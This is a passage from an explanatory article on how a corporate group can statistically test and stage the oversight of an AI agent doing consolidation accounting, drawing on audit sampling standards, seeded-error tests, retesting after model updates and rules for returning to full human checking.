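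A sample of the agent's entries can't reveal entries the agent failed to make. In a similar example from AS 2315, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to start from shipping documents instead of recorded sales. Part of the monthly sample should therefore come from dispatch notes, contracts and supplier invoices. If a document needed for the check is missing, the controller should count the item as a failure, as auditors ordinarily do when they test controls.

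### What a clean record proves

If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
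|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent could therefore get every monthly close right for a year and still have a true failure rate of more than one in five. Lowering the limit to 1% with monthly closes alone would take almost 25 years.

Auditors use the same arithmetic. Under AS 2315, finding no deviations in 60 items can support the conclusion that the true deviation rate is no higher than 5%, but finding two or more generally can't. For 60 items, McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an audit guide, puts the upper limit on that rate at 4.9% with no deviations, 7.7% with one and 10.2% with two.

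The 5% is the PCAOB's example of a tolerable failure rate for a control that auditors want to rely on heavily. That rate is lenient for an agent's entries, because a wrong elimination makes the accounts wrong, while a missing approval may not.

### Why 1,200 entries are not 1,200 trials

Entries in one close share exchange rates, a mapping table, instructions and a model, so one mistake can affect many of them. If every failure affected a whole close, the twelve closes would count as twelve trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 22%. If each close contained 100 entries and a vendor counted every entry as a separate trial, it could claim 1,200 successes and an upper limit of 0.25%.

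Real closes probably fall between the two. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent entries the test is equivalent to by dividing the total number of entries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of entries per close and *r* measures how strongly errors within a close are correlated, from 0 to 1. Even an *r* of 0.1 makes the 1,200 entries equivalent to only about 110 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 2.7%.

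Repeating the same close has a similar problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express the uncertainty in an average score as

variance = (*v* + *q*/*N*) ÷ *M*

Here *M* is the number of different tasks, *N* is the number of runs per task, *v* measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and *q* measures how much the results vary between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the *q* part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

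The paper illustrates this with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times, and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gives a 95% range of about 43 to 53%. Correctly treating them as repeated runs of 20 tasks gives about 34 to 63%, almost three times as wide. More runs also can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, so a controller who reruns the AI on C's simple books a hundred times still knows very little about how it will handle B's.

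Repeated runs of each task are still worth doing because they show which tasks are unstable, which an average doesn't show. One agent might get the same half of its tasks right every time and each of the others right half the time, while another gets each task right 75% of the time. Both average 75%, but the controller could eventually reduce checking only for the first agent's stable half.

### Measuring how many errors the checks find

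One test file can measure the agent, the fixed checks and the reviewers separately, and then the whole process. The reviewers need a new file for each test because they will remember the errors from the last one. This table shows invented results for 60 seeded errors, with amounts in millions of euros.

| Seeded error | Number | Amount each | Agent | Fixed checks | Reviewers | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
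| Mistyped amount | 20 | 0.1 | 14 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Invoice entered twice | 20 | 0.2 | 12 | 17 | 6 | 18 |
| Cost of A's unsold goods missing | 10 | 1.0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost in the wrong line, against policy | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| **Share found by number** | | | 58% | 78% | 43% | 90% |
| **Share found by value** | | | 51% | 64% | 40% | 85% |

The whole process found 54 of 60 errors, or 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so a cautious controller would assume that the process finds only 80% of errors.

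The process was also worse at finding policy errors than errors overall. It found only six of the ten, with an interval from about 31 to 83%. If most of the agent's real errors are breaches of policy, the detection rate is nearer 60% than 90%, and about four times as many errors get through as at 90%.

How much checking the group can drop depends on the result for the whole process. The PCAOB similarly treats controls as a single procedure when they reduce the risk only in combination. The results for each part show what would happen if that part failed and where extra effort would help. In this example, another reviewer with the group's policies open would probably help more than another fixed check on amounts.

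The amount of money at stake should also influence which items people check. Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling, for example because an error in it could exceed the tolerable amount. They can sample the rest, giving larger items a greater chance of selection, and use the errors they find to estimate the total. If the controller checks one in ten small matches and finds errors totalling 0.05, the estimate for all of them is 0.5. That is below the materiality threshold of 0.75, but close enough that the true total could easily exceed it.

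### When earlier results stop counting

Evidence about an agent applies only to the system and the kind of work that the group tested. Several common changes cancel at least part of it:

- **A new model version.** The group has to test the reviewers again as well as the agent, because the new model may make different errors.
- **An acquisition.** C brings its own account codes, contracts and habits. The results for A and B still count, but not for C.
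- **A new chart of accounts.** Every mapping decision needs checking again, and last year's figures may no longer be comparable.
- **A changed exchange-rate source.** Suppose the old source quoted 1.10 dollars per euro and the new one quotes 0.909 euros per dollar. If the agent still divides by the rate, B's profit of $5.5 million becomes €6.05 million instead of €5.00 million. That is a material error.
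- **An unusual transaction.** If no test case included the purchase of another 10% of B, the agent has no record on it, and a person should prepare the entry.

A new version of a model needs retesting even if its average score has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the tasks. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, but a controller who looked only at the average could miss that a new version had become worse at the most important elimination.

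The group should therefore run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. In an expense-monitoring example from Emett and colleagues, the company retrains the model if its precision or recall falls below a set level. People then test the new version alongside the old one, and both the control's owner and the reviewers must approve it.

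Fixed code needs less frequent testing than an AI agent. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) reports that retesting an unchanged automated control every three years is generally considered appropriate, though the audit standard sets no timetable. Three years would be far too long for an agent whose vendor updates the model several times a year.

### When to return to full checking

The controller should write the rules for stepping back before the agent goes live, when there is no deadline to argue against them. These thresholds are illustrations for the example group and don't come from any standard:

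- After any agent error above 0.75, people check everything again, even if a later control caught the error.
- After two errors in the last 60 sampled items of one type, they check every item of that type.
- If the whole process finds fewer than 48 of 60 seeded errors, they check everything until the group has fixed the weak control.
- If the model version, source files or approval record is missing from the log, they treat that close as untested.

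The second rule will sometimes penalise a good agent. If errors are independent, a group of 60 items contains two or more errors about 12% of the time when the true error rate is 1%, and 81% of the time when it is 5%. Finding the worse agent is worth a few unnecessary weeks of checking.

After an error, one clean month isn't enough to justify reducing the checking again. Staff first need to find the cause and look for the same error in other companies and earlier closes, and the agent needs to pass a new set of test cases. If the cause was a shared mapping table or instruction, staff should fully check everything that used it.

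Returning to full checking also requires people who can still do the work. After two years of reviewing small samples, staff may no longer know how to calculate B's translation difference. Having them prepare one close a year without the agent would keep them in practice and provide another parallel run.

### Three stages for the example group

When a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same idea supports giving the agent more freedom in stages. The requirements below are again only illustrations.

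| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence required first | Checking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft matches, entries and explanations | Twelve past closes rerun, with every difference explained | People prepare their own close and check every draft |
| 2 | Clear matches of up to 0.02 with the same invoice number and currency | 300 such matches without an error, and at least 54 of 60 seeded errors found | Ten random small matches a month, and everything else |
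| 3 | Have defined eliminations posted without individual approval | A full parallel year, 60 varied test closes without a wrong elimination, and a new seeded-error test | All fixed checks, a sample of eliminations, and every exception |

In the first stage, the agent only drafts and has no permission to post anything. Staff should record how long they spend checking its drafts and how many errors they find. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes but leaves a person with 11 hours of checking. If the checking takes longer than doing the work by hand, the group has little reason to continue.

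**Clearing small matches.** A and B produce about 30 small matches a month, so collecting 300 takes ten months. If the matches were independent, 300 without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, or fewer than four false matches a year with a total value of about 0.07. But one bad rule could affect many matches at once, so the sampling has to continue. If three of a month's 30 matches are false, checking ten at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one. Over two such months, the chance rises to 92%.

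The break-even rule for checking explains why checks on small matches can be reduced first, as long as the controller uses the upper limit on the error rate. Using the observed rate of zero would justify dropping every check after a single clean trial. Suppose a small match takes 5 minutes to check and a missed error takes 2 hours to correct. If the check always finds the error, it is worth doing at error rates above 4.2%, and 72 clean independent trials are enough to bring the upper limit below that. If an elimination takes 10 minutes to check and an error in it takes 20 hours to correct later, the break-even rate is 0.8%, which requires about 360 clean trials.

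**Posting defined eliminations.** The group has too few eliminations to collect 360 real examples in a reasonable time, so the third stage relies more on fixed code. The agent can propose three entries, which eliminate A's sales to B, the debt between them, and the unrealised profit. Fixed code independently calculates each amount from approved records and posts the entry only if the amounts agree and all other checks pass. A person has approved this rule in advance and should also agree it with the auditors. Any difference goes to a person.

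The 60 test closes should vary A's margin, B's stock, the goods in transit and the exchange rates. If they are representative and independent, and all 60 are clean, the agent's failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. If the controls then catch at least 80% of its errors, about 1% of closes would be wrong, or about one every eight years. With only twelve clean closes, the same calculation gives 4.4%, or about one every two years. The 1% figure applies only to situations included in the test closes, so the evidence has to include a real year end.

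At every stage, people still decide whether P controls a company, which accounting policy applies, how to treat an unusual transaction, whether a price change between A and B is justified, and what to do about a difference nobody can explain. A person also decides whether to move the agent to the next stage, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on faster closes or fewer staff. Hall warns that companies will always be tempted to remove the human reviewers, because paying for both agents and people costs more.
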